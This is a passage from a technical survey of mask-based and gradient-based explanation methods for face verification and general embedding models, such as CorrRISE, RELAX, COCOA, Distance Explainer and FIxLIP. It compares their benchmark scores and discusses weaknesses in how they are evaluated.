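| xSSAB | white-box | 27.02 | 83.69 | 48.06 | 93.41 |
| Adapted RISE | black-box | 34.46 | 82.82 | – | – |

For similarity maps, CorrRISE leads in deletion and practically ties with xFace in insertion. It also leads on two harder collections, CPLFW, which varies pose, and CALFW, which varies age. The identification test removes pixels from the probe and counts how often the right person still ranks first. The order there is similar, but the gaps are smaller. CorrRISE has a deletion score of 14.30%, FGGB 14.67% and xFace 15.16%.

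Small differences in these scores mean little. In Lu and colleagues' paper on FGGB, FGGB leads with a deletion score of 24.18% on LFW, against 24.51% for CorrRISE. The same team used the same test both times, but the ArcFace networks differed slightly in accuracy.

CorrRISE's 11-point lead over the adapted RISE in deletion is too large to dismiss in this way, but its cause is unclear. Lu and colleagues tried three ways of filling the patches in CorrRISE's masks, and the choice changed its deletion score by at most 1.3 points.

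For dissimilarity maps, the order reverses. CorrRISE comes last in both tests, and the two gradient methods score about 30 points better than both black-box methods in deletion. The insertion scores differ by only about three points, so the evidence for the gradient methods comes mostly from the deletion test.

A dissimilarity map scores well on the deletion test if removing only a few of its top-ranked pixels makes the system accept two different people as the same person. However, Lu and colleagues' test apparently masks both photographs, and two masked faces can match falsely. If the two maps rank the same regions first, the black patches will fall in the same places on both faces, which might produce a false match even if the system had not used those regions to tell the faces apart. Masking only one photograph would show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

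### Why more masks don't help

Lu and colleagues also varied the number of masks in CorrRISE:

| Masks | Same person, deletion | Same person, insertion | Different people, deletion | Different people, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.76 | 86.95 | 80.98 | 88.63 |
| 500 | 23.58 | 87.15 | 80.17 | 89.93 |
| 1,000 | 23.37 | 87.15 | 79.64 | 90.23 |
| 1,500 | 23.35 | 87.15 | 79.45 | 90.16 |

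Most of the improvement from adding masks comes within the first 500. Going from 100 to 1,500 masks reduces sampling noise by a factor of almost four but improves the deletion score for pairs of different people by only 1.5 points, so sampling noise can't explain the 35-point gap to FGGB.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to non-matching pairs already having a low similarity, which masking barely changes. For example, covering the eyes with a patch can lower a similarity of 0.80 much more than one of 0.05.

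This is probably only part of the reason, because CorrRISE's correlation doesn't depend on the size of the changes, and the network's output has no measurement error that could hide small ones.

The more basic problem may be that a black patch can't make two faces match. If two people have very different noses, covering one nose removes that difference but doesn't supply the other person's nose, and the rest of their faces still differ. The small changes that CorrRISE records may then depend more on how the network responds to black patches than on which features differ.

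Gradient methods have more information about such pairs. A similarity near zero can be the sum of large positive and negative products that cancel out. xSSAB and FGGB use the individual products, whereas a black-box method can use only their sum.

A test by Huber and colleagues suggests that black-box methods can find dissimilar regions when the rest of the two faces agrees. They pasted 27 small patches into one photograph of each LFW pair. In same-person pairs, the patches came from a stranger's face. This raised the share of false non-matches, or same-person pairs wrongly rejected, from 0.3% to 64.9% with the ElasticFace-Arc network. In pairs of different people, the patches similarly increased false matches.

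Huber and colleagues then restored the original pixels in the order each map gave, starting with the most dissimilar if the system had rejected the pair. A good map ranks the foreign patches early, so the errors disappear sooner and the area under the error curve is smaller. For falsely rejected pairs on ElasticFace-Arc, the area was about 5 for xFace, 8.04 for xSSAB and 11.99 for a random order. xFace beat xSSAB for both kinds of error on all four networks, although Huber and colleagues had developed xSSAB themselves.

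xFace located dissimilar regions better than xSSAB in same-person pairs with foreign patches, but did much worse in Lu and colleagues' deletion test on different people. The tests differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if masking works for a few dissimilar patches and fails when the whole face is different.

### Pasting in the other face

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to use pixels from the other face. For each mask M, they build a composite that shows face A where the mask hides pixels and face B everywhere else:

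$$A_{\text{reg}}=A\odot(1-M)+B\odot M$$

They then add the similarity between this composite and B to the usual score, with a negative weight λ:

$$\text{score}=s(A\odot M,\,B)+\lambda\,s(A_{\text{reg}},\,B),\qquad \lambda=\frac{s(A,B)-1}{s(A,B)+1}$$

The weight on the extra term depends on the similarity of the unmasked pair. At a similarity of 0.80 the weight is −0.11, so the extra term hardly matters, but at a similarity of 0.05 the weight is −0.90 and the extra term dominates.

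Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.05, very different noses and similar cheeks. With invented numbers:

| Position of the patch | Masked A and B | Composite and B | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nose | 0.06 | 0.70 | −0.57 |
| cheek | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.76 |

The ordinary scores differ by only 0.01, but the combined scores differ by 0.19 because giving B the nose of A changes B's face a lot. The score is higher when the patch covers the nose, so the correlation marks the nose as dissimilar.

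For pairs of different people in LFW, this improved the deletion score from 79.64% to 63.65% and the insertion score from 90.23% to 93.60%. The insertion score is now slightly better than that of both gradient methods, but the deletion score is still much worse than FGGB's 44.99%. On CPLFW, where poses differ, deletion improved only from 53.70% to 50.18%, compared with 29.01% for FGGB. Pasting by position works less well there, presumably because the same position can show an eye in one photograph and a cheek in the other.

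The similarity maps get only slightly worse. On LFW, the deletion score worsened from 23.37% to 23.46% and the insertion score rose by 0.02 points. The largest loss was 1.2 points, for insertion on CPLFW. The composites also need their own runs of the network, which roughly doubles the computation.

The new term also has a weakness. A pasted patch can change B's embedding because its edges are visible or because the network depends heavily on that part of any face. One control would be to paste in patches from another photograph of B. If those changed the similarity almost as much, the map would show where the network is sensitive rather than where the two people differ.

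### Comparisons since 2024

Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, avoid masking altogether by building a network whose similarity is already a sum of local parts. RRFNet-28 cuts each face into 33 overlapping patches of 28 by 28 pixels and computes an embedding f for each one without access to the rest of the face. The average of these is the embedding of the whole face, so the similarity of two faces can be written as

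$$s(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j f_i^A\cdot f_j^B}{\lVert\sum_i f_i^A\rVert\ \lVert\sum_j f_j^B\rVert}$$

Each of the 33 × 33 = 1,089 pairs of patches contributes one term, and the saliency map comes directly from these terms. This design does not seem to reduce recognition accuracy. RRFNet-56, a version with five larger patches, averaged 95.69% over seven collections, compared with 95.09% for ArcFace trained on the same photographs.

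Ozturk and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on same-person pairs only, and tracked the similarity instead of the accuracy. Their LFW results, with times per pair on an ordinary processor, were:

| Network and map | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRFNet-28, own map | 0.199 | 0.822 | 0.29 |
| ArcFace, xFace | 0.282 | 0.787 | 61 |
| ArcFace, xSSAB | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.52 |
| ArcFace, random map | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.11 |

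xFace is slow because it needs 2,260 runs of the network for each explanation, a count that Huber and colleagues had also given. In some of Ozturk and colleagues' examples its scores fall to the level of chance. xSSAB's average insertion score is no better than that of a random map.

RRFNet-28's lead over xFace is harder to interpret because the two maps explain different networks. One network's similarity may simply fall faster under masking than the other's. Running xFace on RRFNet-28 would remove this difference. RRFNet-28 also explains only its own decisions, so it cannot help someone who needs to explain a system already in use.

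FAME, the gradient-based method of Zhang and Günther, works on existing networks and adapts a technique for fooling them. It changes the pixels of one photograph in 500 small steps, each in the direction that lowers its similarity to the other fastest. The map shows how much each pixel has changed by the end, after some blurring. Raising the similarity instead gives a dissimilarity map.

Zhang and Günther compared FAME with CorrRISE and FGGB on three networks and eight sets of pairs, which included faces with sunglasses or scarves, surveillance camera images and profile views. They altered only the probe. On the largest network, FAME beat CorrRISE on six of the eight sets in deletion and six in insertion, mostly by less than two points. On pairs of frontal and profile photographs, for example, FAME scored 55.82% in deletion and 96.24% in insertion, compared with 56.31% and 96.07% for CorrRISE.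 The largest gap was in deletion on frontal pairs, where FAME scored 65.70% and CorrRISE 86.46%, although CorrRISE was slightly ahead in insertion on those pairs.

These scores aren't comparable with those of Lu and colleagues. The scores here hardly fall below 50%, probably because half of the pairs show different people and a system that rejects every pair is right about that half. Zhang and Günther gave CorrRISE 500 masks instead of 1,000, which should matter little given the results above. They reimplemented FGGB because they found no public code. Run one pair at a time, their version took about 14 seconds per pair, compared with 11 for CorrRISE and 3 for FAME, so a gradient method is not always faster than masking.

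Most of these methods did best in tests run by their own developers. xFace is an exception. Its developers published only example maps, and its good scores come from tests run by competing developers, so the evidence for its similarity maps is more independent than the evidence for CorrRISE's.

There is less evidence on dissimilarity maps, which only the team that developed CorrRISE and FGGB scored separately on pairs of different people. Zhang and Günther doubt that dissimilar regions always make sense, and they left these maps out of their scores. In their examples, CorrRISE often marked the background as dissimilar, which they consider wrong because the background doesn't influence the embedding. FGGB's dissimilarity maps were largely empty. They attribute this to FGGB's sensitivity to the threshold, but the examples were all same-person pairs, which may have had few dissimilar regions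 to mark.

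## How do random masks explain distances in general embedding models?

Face recognition networks learn embeddings only to tell people apart, but other embedding models are more general. Some learn from unlabelled photographs, and other programs use their embeddings to search or cluster images. Others embed photographs and sentences in the same space, so that a program can compare a picture with a caption. Random masks can explain these models too, but the experimenter has to choose what to compare the masked image with. The simplest choice is the original image.

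### RELAX: comparing an image with masked copies of itself

The single numbers in an embedding rarely have a clear meaning, so there is no equivalent of a class probability to explain. RELAX, the method of Wickstrøm and colleagues, looks for the parts of an image that determine its embedding as a whole. It masks the image as RISE does and measures the cosine similarity s between the embedding h of the whole image and the embedding h̄ of each masked copy. The importance of the pixel in row i and column j, and the uncertainty of that importance, are

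$$R_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[s(h,\bar h)\,M_{ij}\bigr],\qquad U_{ij}=\operatorname{Var}\bigl[s(h,\bar h)\,M_{ij}\bigr]$$

The program behind their experiments computes something slightly different. It divides each pixel's total by how visible that pixel was over all the masks:

$$\hat R_{ij}=\frac{\sum_n s_n\,M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

This is a RISE map that uses similarity to the original as the score. The program divides by each pixel's actual visibility instead of its expected visibility, so a constant similarity would give an exactly flat map. Dividing this way avoids the noise that centring removes.

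The program's uncertainty for a pixel is the variance of the similarity over the masks that show that pixel. If the similarity is 0.9 in half of these masks and 0.5 in the other half, depending on whether a second object is visible, the standard deviation is 0.2, and more masks do not reduce it. But with 3,000 masks, the average of 0.7 is accurate to about 0.005. A high uncertainty can therefore mean that the similarity depends on what else is visible, even if the pixel's importance is known precisely.

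A variant called U-RELAX sets a pixel's importance to zero if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold was the image's median uncertainty, so U-RELAX zeroed about half of the pixels in every map.

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on three ResNet50 networks. One had learned from labelled photographs. The other two, SimCLR and SwAV, had learned without labels, by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same photograph. The table shows how often the most important pixel lay on an object, in percent:

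| Network | VOC, RELAX | VOC, best gradient map | COCO, RELAX | COCO, best gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained with labels | 72.6 | 67.1 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| SimCLR | 68.7 | 60.1 | 85.2 | 75.9 |
| SwAV | 67.8 | 60.0 | 84.7 | 76.4 |

Any object in the photograph counted as a hit, which makes chance hits more likely. The gradient maps were also weak baselines. The gradient of the similarity can't be used here, because an image's similarity to itself is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero. Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients of all the numbers in the embedding, and positive and negative effects can cancel out in that average. RELAX also scored best in a test that removes pixels and observes how a classifier responds, but the classifier was AlexNet, a different network from the ones the maps explained.

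In the user study, 13 people looked at six maps for each of ten photographs and chose the one that best matched how they would explain the photograph's important content. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes and U-RELAX 29, while the three gradient maps together got 21 and a random map got one. The votes therefore measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the network. The participants were also mostly from one country and of similar age.

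RELAX is more informative when it compares several models on one photograph. In a picture with one bird in front and another in the background, SimCLR's embedding depended little on the one in the background, while the other two networks used both. Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) are an older embedding that a fixed formula computes from the edges in an image. For a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the RELAX map of the HOG embedding emphasised a cord running along the stairs. We would expect this from a formula that responds to sharp lines, so the example is close to a test with a known answer.

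### REPEAT: is a pixel certainly important?

In 2024, Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced RELAX's measure of uncertainty. In their example, a pixel has an importance of 5.6 ± 1.2 on a map where anything above 2 counts as important, so it is almost certainly important even though its exact value is uncertain.

REPEAT makes K = 10 RELAX maps of the same image with new masks each time. In each map it marks the pixels above the map's mean as important, and then calculates

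$$\bar p_{ij}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} I_{ij}(k)\,\frac{R_{ij}(k)}{A(k)},\qquad U_{ij}=\bar p_{ij}\,(1-\bar p_{ij})$$

where I is 1 if the pixel is above the mean and 0 if not, and A is the highest value in the map. Without the factor R/A, p̄ would be the share of maps in which the pixel is important. A pixel that was important in all ten maps would have an uncertainty of zero, and one that was important in five would have the maximum of 0.25.

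The factor R/A preserves the ranking among important pixels, but it distorts the uncertainty. A pixel that is above the mean in all ten maps, at 60% of the highest value, gets p̄ = 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.24, as if it were above the mean in only some of them. The distortion is small if all the values in a map are close together, as in the earlier example with values from 0.79 to 0.81.

Apart from this distortion, REPEAT measures sampling noise. With enough masks per map, all ten maps would agree on nearly every pixel, so the result depends on the number of masks, which was about 1,000 per map.

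REPEAT's importance maps located objects as well as RELAX's did, but the two methods differed in their uncertainty estimates. Wickstrøm and colleagues mixed everyday photographs from VOC with satellite images and tried to tell them apart by uncertainty, expecting the unfamiliar satellite images to have more. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance, REPEAT scored 1.000 on a ResNet50 and 0.973 on a vision transformer, while RELAX scored 0.000 on both. A score of zero means that RELAX separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction, with less uncertainty for the satellite images. REPEAT's uncertainty is not a reliable warning that an image is unfamiliar either, because it scored only 0.001 on the transformer when small pictures of clothes replaced the satellite images. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect the cause is the black backgrounds of these pictures, which REPEAT marks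 as unimportant with little uncertainty.

Ten maps of 1,000 masks require 10,000 runs of the network. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) avoids these runs by training a second network to predict a mask directly. The second network learns to hide as much of an image as possible while keeping the embedding close to the original. It can then explain a new image without any random masks. However, its training uses gradients from the explained model, so this is a white-box method, and a second network must be trained for each new model.

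### Comparing with chosen examples

RELAX can only explain why an image has its own embedding. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, wanted to ask other questions, such as which parts of a dog photograph make its embedding similar to those of cats. Their method, COCOA, replaces the original image with two sets of examples. The corpus C contains images of the kind the user asks about, and the foil contains m images v₁ to v_m for contrast. The score of a masked image x is its average similarity to the corpus minus its average similarity to the foil:

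$$\gamma(x)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}s(x,c)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}s(x,v_j)$$

Like the non-mate in a triplet of faces, the foil cancels out whatever makes the image similar to everything. COCOA needs no more runs per mask than RELAX. If all embeddings have length one, γ is the dot product of the masked image's embedding with a fixed vector, the mean corpus embedding minus the mean foil embedding. The program computes this vector only once.

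COCOA works with any method that explains a single number. Lin and colleagues combined it with RISE and two gradient methods. In their deletion and insertion tests, they tracked the probability that a classifier built on the embeddings gave to the class of the corpus. With RISE, and with explained images from the same class as the corpus, the results were:

| Score for each mask | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
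|---|---|---|---|---|
| similarity to the original (RELAX) | 0.396 | 0.160 | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| similarity to the original minus foil | 0.424 | 0.141 | 0.730 | 0.534 |
| similarity to the corpus | 0.394 | 0.166 | 0.701 | 0.617 |
| similarity to the corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.456 | 0.126 | 0.840 | 0.415 |
| random map | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.624 | 0.629 |

A corpus without a foil did no better than RELAX, so the improvement depends on the foil. A foil can also reduce sampling noise in an uncentred RISE map, because it brings the average score closer to zero. But COCOA also improved maps from gradient methods, which don't have this kind of noise, so noise reduction can't fully explain the improvement.

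When the corpus came from another class, RELAX did worse than a random map on the X-rays (0.330 against 0.406 on the insertion metric), while COCOA scored 0.590. RELAX's poor result is unsurprising, since it receives no information about the corpus.

The corpus can be a single image. In one example, Lin and colleagues compared altered copies of a dog photograph with the original, using random photographs as the foil. The maps highlighted the dog's face in every copy that the classifier still labelled correctly. In a copy rotated 90 degrees, which the classifier labelled a llama, the map highlighted the dog's body.

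The corpus can also be a sentence if the model is CLIP, whose image and text networks are trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Lin and colleagues used captions of the form "This is a photo of a P", took similar captions for other classes as the foil, and used 20,000 masks per map. In a photograph of a bicycle and a car, the map for each word highlighted the matching object. With the right pair of captions, other maps separated a bee from a flower and a mountain from clouds. These are selected examples, and Lin and colleagues warn that a map cannot explain a concept the model has not learned.

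### Distance Explainer

Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, return to a single pair of inputs. Their method differs from RISE mainly in what it does with the scores. It uses them only to rank the masks, then compares the masks at the two ends of the ranking:

```
inputs: model f, explained input e, reference input r,
        number of masks N, selected share q = 0.10

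b = f(r)                          # the reference, embedded once
for i = 1 to N:
    M[i] = random mask, made as in RISE
    d[i] = 1 - cosine(f(e * M[i]), b)

near = the q*N masks with the smallest distances
far  = the q*N masks with the largest distances
return sum of near - sum of far
```

Most of their experiments used 1,000 masks, so every map came from the 100 masks at each end, and the other 800 had no effect on it. In the accompanying software, dianna-ai's *distance_explainer*, the user supplies the reference as a precomputed embedding, so the reference can be a photograph, a caption or anything else the model can embed. Only the input being explained needs a masking method.

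With this order of subtraction, positive values mark regions that bring the two inputs closer, and negative values mark regions that move them apart. The paper describes the sign in two ways. When Meijer and Bos compare ways of selecting masks, they add the masks with small distances and subtract those with large ones, as above. Earlier in the paper, they link large distances to the most salient regions, which fits the pixels a mask hides but not those it shows. Users can check the sign in their version of the software with a pair whose answer is obvious, such as a photograph showing both a dog and a car, paired with a photograph of a dog.

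For that pair, suppose the distance to the dog photograph is 0.1 if only the dog is visible, 0.4 if both are, 0.7 if neither is, and 0.9 if only the car is. A patch of lawn has no effect. The three regions have eight possible masks. The two masks with the smallest distances show the dog and hide the car, and the two with the largest show the car and hide the dog. Lawn is visible in one mask of each group. If we average each region's visibility within each group and subtract the large-distance average from the small-distance average, the dog gets 1 − 0 = 1, the car 0 − 1 = −1 and the lawn 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

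The map's signs are right, but its sizes are misleading. It gives the dog and the car equal strength, although showing the dog lowers the average distance by 0.55 and showing the car raises it by only 0.25.

### How ranking relates to RISE

RISE and Distance Explainer use closely related calculations, though they seem to work in opposite directions. For each pixel, RISE averages the scores of the masks that keep it, while Distance Explainer starts from the masks with extreme scores and averages how visible the pixel was in them.

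Let g be 1 for a mask in the near group, −1 for one in the far group and 0 for all others. With the sums divided by the size of each group, the Distance Explainer map is

$$D(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(\lambda)\mid\text{near}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[M(\lambda)\mid\text{far}\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,M(\lambda)]}{q}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}{q}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,M(\lambda)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

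The last fraction is the RISE formula with g as the score. If every pixel has the same keep probability, the factor before it is a constant. Distance Explainer is therefore RISE with a coarser, three-valued score. Since the two groups are the same size, the average of g is zero, so the map is also centred.

Meijer and Bos started with ordinary weighting, but found that the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001 from mask to mask. The weights were therefore almost equal, and the maps barely distinguished one mask from another. This can happen, for example, with one of their two models, an image classifier whose 1,000 class probabilities served as the embedding. If it assigns nearly all the probability to "bee" for one photograph and to "fly" for the other, the two embeddings are almost at right angles, and the cosine distance stays close to 1 under most masks.

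The map is noisy because the distance has a large constant part, not because the differences are small. With 1,000 binary masks, p = 0.5 and a distance near 1, the sampling noise of an uncentred map is about 1/√1000 = 0.032, more than 300 times the differences of 0.0001. Subtracting the mean distance first reduces the noise to about 0.000003. The remaining values are tiny, but plotting software scales them to the full colour range.

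They first tried to fix this by using a weight of about 20 raised to the power of the distance. A difference of 0.0001 in distance changes this weight by only 0.03%, so nearly all of the constant part remains. They abandoned the approach because they had to adjust the base for every new input.

Ranking may still have an advantage over centring if a few masks produce far larger changes than the rest, because those masks would dominate a centred average but count at most once each in a ranking. Meijer and Bos didn't compare the two or try a correlation as in CorrRISE, though they could do both with the masks and distances they already had.

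They varied the share of masks they selected. The maps looked much the same with 10% from each end as with 50% from each end, which uses every mask. A calculation that assumes normally distributed distances and small pixel effects gives the same result. Selecting 10% from each end is as precise as a centred map made with 62% of the masks, and selecting 50% is as precise as one made with 64%. The best share is about 27% from each end, which is as precise as a centred map made with 81% of the masks. So if the distances are close to normal, ranking wastes runs at any share.

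### Bees, flies and bicycles

Meijer and Bos tested the method with CLIP on ten image-caption pairs and with the classifier on a similarly small set of image pairs. When they compared a bee with a fly, the map marked the wings as bringing the two closer and the stripes as moving them apart. In a picture of a dog and a car, whichever object matched the reference reduced the distance, and the other increased it. For a flower and a car, the map showed nothing that brought them closer. The maps for image-caption pairs looked similar but less sharp.

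Meijer and Bos checked two of the image pairs by deleting pixels in the order the map ranked them. For two bees, deleting the 15% of pixels that contributed most to the similarity raised the distance almost to its maximum, while random deletion had little effect until more than half of the image was missing. For the bee and the fly, deleting the regions that increased the distance, such as the stripes, clearly reduced the distance. But deleting the regions that brought the two closer changed the distance no more than random deletion did. The deletion test therefore doesn't support the finding that wings make a bee resemble a fly, although the finding looks plausible. Meijer and Bos explain that the classifier's confidence in the bee was already so high that the fly-like parts had almost no influence.

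In the comparison of two bees, the map gave little weight to the stripes of the explained bee. Meijer and Bos suggest this was because the explained bee is a painting with a stronger stripe pattern than the reference bee. As with the black sheep, we can't confirm from the map which feature of the region made the difference. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) approach this problem by changing the embeddings instead of the pixels. They find directions in the embedding space that correspond to concepts, move the embeddings of a pair along each direction, and measure how the similarity changes.

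### How stable are the maps?

To test robustness, Meijer and Bos added slight noise to the explained image and measured how much the map changed relative to its own size. The change was small, at 0.06 for the bee and fly pair and 0.04 for the pair of bees. Because they used the same 500 masks before and after adding the noise, both maps shared much of their sampling error. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates small changes to the image, but not that a user with new masks would get the same map.

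They measured the effect of new masks separately, as the standard deviation of each pixel's value between runs. The last column below is a calculation of what a model that returned random distances would produce. It assumes that each map is a difference of averages and that the mask values have a standard deviation of a third:

| Masks | Measured, three image pairs | Expected for random distances |
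|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.139 to 0.140 | 0.149 |
| 500 | 0.062 to 0.064 | 0.067 |
| 2,000 | 0.031 to 0.032 | 0.033 |

The measured values are almost the same for all three pairs and only slightly below those for random distances. The decline therefore comes from averaging masks and is no evidence that the maps are right. Meijer and Bos settled on 1,000 masks, but some details needed 5,000 to become stable. One such detail, in a picture of a dog and two cars, was a spot on a wheel that moved the picture away from the caption "a dog".

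In their randomization test, they shuffled the weights of the classifier VGG16, layer by layer, and correlated the new maps with the original one. When they shuffled the layers cumulatively, the correlation fell after the first layer to 0.09 if they started from the output and to 0.30 if they started from the input, then mostly stayed near zero or below. A map that depends on the model should change this way. Puzzlingly, when they shuffled only one layer at a time, several maps hardly changed, with correlations as high as 0.92.

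Meijer and Bos suggest that the weights in those layers may be so similar that shuffling them makes little difference. The test program may also be faulty, because two maps that should have been identical, each with only the first layer shuffled, differed. Measuring how much shuffling each layer changes the classifier's output would help to distinguish these explanations.

The Distance Explainer paper does not compare its method with any other. It states that its authors knew of no existing method for explaining individual decisions about embeddings. This overlooks RELAX and COCOA, as well as SBSM and the pairwise version of RISE, both from 2019. Lin and colleagues had also used random masks with CLIP to separate a bicycle from a car in one photograph. Distance Explainer's new steps are ranking the masks and selecting from both ends of the ranking, but whether these steps improve the maps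 has not been tested.

### Different keep probabilities, different maps

Their most useful experiment varied the keep probability, p. For the bee and its captions, values between about 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, and more extreme values added noisy spots. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels when p was between 0.01 and 0.1, and the body of the car when p was between 0.2 and 0.9.

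Neither map needs to be wrong, because a region's effect depends on p, as it did for the two Pomeranians. A wheel on its own may well look like part of a bicycle. Suppose the similarity to "a bicycle" is 0.5 for the wheels alone, 0.2 for the body alone, 0.2 for both and 0.1 for neither. Showing each part then changes the average similarity as follows:

| Keep probability | Effect of the wheels | Effect of the body |
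|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.38 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | +0.04 | −0.26 |

The wheels dominate at the lowest keep probability p and the body at the highest, although the model is the same. A map of a pair is therefore incomplete without its value of p. Meijer and Bos recommend trying several values and suggest that one could combine the maps. But a combined map would hide the interaction between the wheels and the body that causes the difference.

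Grid size also matters, but mainly for detail and noise. For the bee, grids of 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 were too coarse. Grids between 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 outlined parts such as the wings more precisely, and beyond 32 by 32 the map was mostly noise without more masks. Captions needed more masks than image pairs to reach the same clarity.

Very low keep probabilities are also risky because the model receives almost blank images. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) shows that sparse images with no recognisable content can be the best match for a chosen target in an open version of CLIP and in DINOv3, an image embedding model. Random masks are unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance, but Distance Explainer builds its map from only the masks that gave the most extreme distances.

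Some evidence suggests that the fill matters little at ordinary settings. When Wickstrøm and colleagues filled the hidden areas with random noise instead of zeros, RELAX's localisation scores changed by at most three percentage points. But that test used half-visible photographs and measured only how well the maps matched the objects. To check the car map at p = 0.05, one could repeat the run with a different fill. If the wheels no longer stood out, the first map would have reflected the blank surroundings as much as the wheels.

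## Can separate maps show which parts of two inputs match each other?

Separate maps show which parts of each input mattered, but not which parts the model matched with each other. For example, maps that mark the eyes and the mouth in two faces could look exactly the same whether the model matched eyes with eyes and mouth with mouth, as most readers will assume, or matched the eyes of each face with the mouth of the other.

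### Two models with identical maps

The following two models are invented for illustration. Photographs A and B each consist of eyes and a mouth. The mask values m₁ and m₂ are 1 if the eyes and the mouth of A are visible and 0 if they are hidden, and n₁ and n₂ are the same for B. One model matches like with like, and the other matches crosswise:

$$s_{\text{straight}}=\frac{m_1n_1+m_2n_2}{2},\qquad s_{\text{crossed}}=\frac{m_1n_2+m_2n_1}{2}$$

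The crossed model is odd for faces, but it would be natural for two photographs in which a dog and a car had swapped sides.

If B is unmasked, n₁ and n₂ are both 1, and both formulas become (m₁ + m₂)/2. The two models then give the same score for every mask of A, so no method that masks only A can distinguish them. The same is true of masking only B.

When both photographs are masked independently, the straight and crossed models can give different scores, but the difference disappears when the scores are averaged into separate maps. Suppose the eyes of A are visible and every other part has a keep probability of p. In the straight model, n₁ averages p and m₂n₂ averages p², so the average score is (p + p²)/2. The crossed model has the same average because n₂ also averages p. With the eyes of A hidden, both averages are p²/2. Showing the eyes therefore adds p/2 in both models, and by symmetry,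 showing any other part adds the same amount.

The difference appears only in particular combinations:

| Visible in A | Visible in B | Straight model | Crossed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| eyes | eyes | 0.5 | 0 |
| eyes | mouth | 0 | 0.5 |
| mouth | eyes | 0 | 0.5 |
| mouth | mouth | 0.5 | 0 |

To measure the interaction of two parts i and j, one compares four scores while the other parts stay as they are:

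$$\Delta_{ij}=u(\text{both visible})-u(\text{only }i)-u(\text{only }j)+u(\text{neither})$$

For the two pairs of eyes, this value is 0.5 in the straight model and 0 in the crossed one, so four comparisons are enough to check a single suspected match. With real photographs, identical black patches on both faces can raise the "neither" score and make unrelated parts look matched. Using a different fill in each photograph should reduce this problem.

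### Dividing a similarity among pairs

Hamilton and colleagues call separate maps first-order explanations and tables of matching parts second-order ones. For a second-order explanation, they treat the parts of both images as players in one cooperative game and the similarity as the payout. Each group of parts S gets a Harsanyi dividend, which is the amount left after subtracting the dividends of all smaller groups inside it:

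$$d(S)=u(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}d(T)$$

In the straight model, the two pairs of eyes have a dividend of 0.5, the two mouths have another, and all other dividends are zero. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of the group, so each of the four parts gets 0.25. It gives the same values for the crossed model. The Shapley-Taylor index splits each dividend among pairs instead:

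$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{d(T)}{\binom{|T|}{2}}$$

A dividend of 0.3 that belongs to three parts adds 0.1 to each of their three pairs. In the two invented models, every dividend belongs to a single pair, so the index recovers the matches exactly.

Hamilton and colleagues call their account axiomatic because the Shapley value is the only way to divide a score that meets four conditions: it gives interchangeable parts equal shares, gives nothing to parts that have no effect, adds each part's shares when scores are added, and distributes the whole score. The Shapley-Taylor index meets similar conditions for pairs. These conditions determine how to divide the score, but they don't ensure that the scores of masked images reflect how the model handles whole ones.

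Estimating each pair separately would take too many runs, so Hamilton and colleagues fit one model to the scores of random masks, with a coefficient for each part and each pair. They weight the masks so that the fit converges to the Shapley-Taylor indices. On small random networks with 15 inputs, this often took a tenth of the evaluations. For photographs, they cut each image into 50 superpixels and used 20,000 samples, compared with 5,000 for their first-order maps.

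To test a table, they picked an object in one photograph, used the table to find its counterpart in the other, hid everything else in both photographs and measured the remaining similarity. On VOC photographs, the second-order versions of LIME and SHAP scored between 0.54 and 0.77 across four networks. A two-sided version of SBSM, the sliding-block method, scored between 0.48 and 0.74. The comparison has no random baseline, and hiding large areas of both photographs may have raised every score.

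Some networks average the feature vectors of all image positions and compare two images by the dot product of their averages. These networks need no masks, because their similarity score is already a sum over pairs of positions, much as in the face network RRFNet-28. With cosine similarity, the terms of this sum no longer give the exact effect of hiding a position, because hiding it also changes the vector length by which the whole sum is divided.

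### FIxLIP: a pairwise fit for images and captions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, apply a pairwise fit to CLIP and similar models. Their method, FIxLIP, explains the similarity of a photograph and a caption. Its parts are the square patches into which the model divides the image and the tokens of the caption, which are words or pieces of words. It works as follows:

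1. Draw random masks for the image and for the caption, keeping each patch and token with probability p.
2. Set the hidden patches to zero after preprocessing, and make the text network ignore the hidden tokens.
3. Compute an embedding for each masked image and each masked caption.
4. Compare every masked image with every masked caption.
5. Fit a model with pairwise terms to all these similarities.

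For a set M of visible patches and tokens, the fitted model predicts the similarity

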